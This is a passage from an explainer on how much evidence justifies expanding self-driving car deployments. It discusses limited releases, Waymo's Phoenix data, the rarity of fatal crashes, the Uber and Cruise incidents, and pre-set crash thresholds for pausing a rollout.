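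| A crash rate clearly below a matched human benchmark on public roads | Expansion in similar conditions | Performance in different conditions, and the rate of very rare crashes |

The retrained policy in the invented example qualifies only for further testing. It has fewer simulated crashes than the benchmark, but nobody has compared it with an attentive driver or checked the simulator.

A limited release restricts where and in what conditions the vehicle drives. Waymo describes starting in a small area and adding areas and harder conditions later, sometimes within months. The restrictions limit the harm if the tests missed a problem, and the driving provides evidence that simulation can't. This approach works only if someone collects the crash and mileage data. IIHS president David Harkey warned that the current US data system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

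Waymo's record in Phoenix supports expansion within Phoenix and to similar places. It is weaker evidence about a snowy city, because none of the cities in Waymo's data gets much snow. A company entering such a city should start with another limited release, even if it has driven hundreds of millions of miles elsewhere.

Deaths are too rare for the same kind of comparison. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven enough miles to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes. A single crash can also affect deployment more than any crash rate. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise vehicle later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. According to Teoh and colleagues, these two crashes were enough to shut down the companies' programmes.

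Companies should decide before a limited release which results would make them pause it. In Austin, for example, a company could plan to review its crashes after 555,000 miles. At the human crash rate, the chance of five or more police-reportable crashes over that distance would be less than 5%, so five would be a good reason to stop adding vehicles. One or two crashes would justify continuing the limited release, but not expanding it. A serious crash caused by the vehicle should lead to an immediate review, whatever the total.
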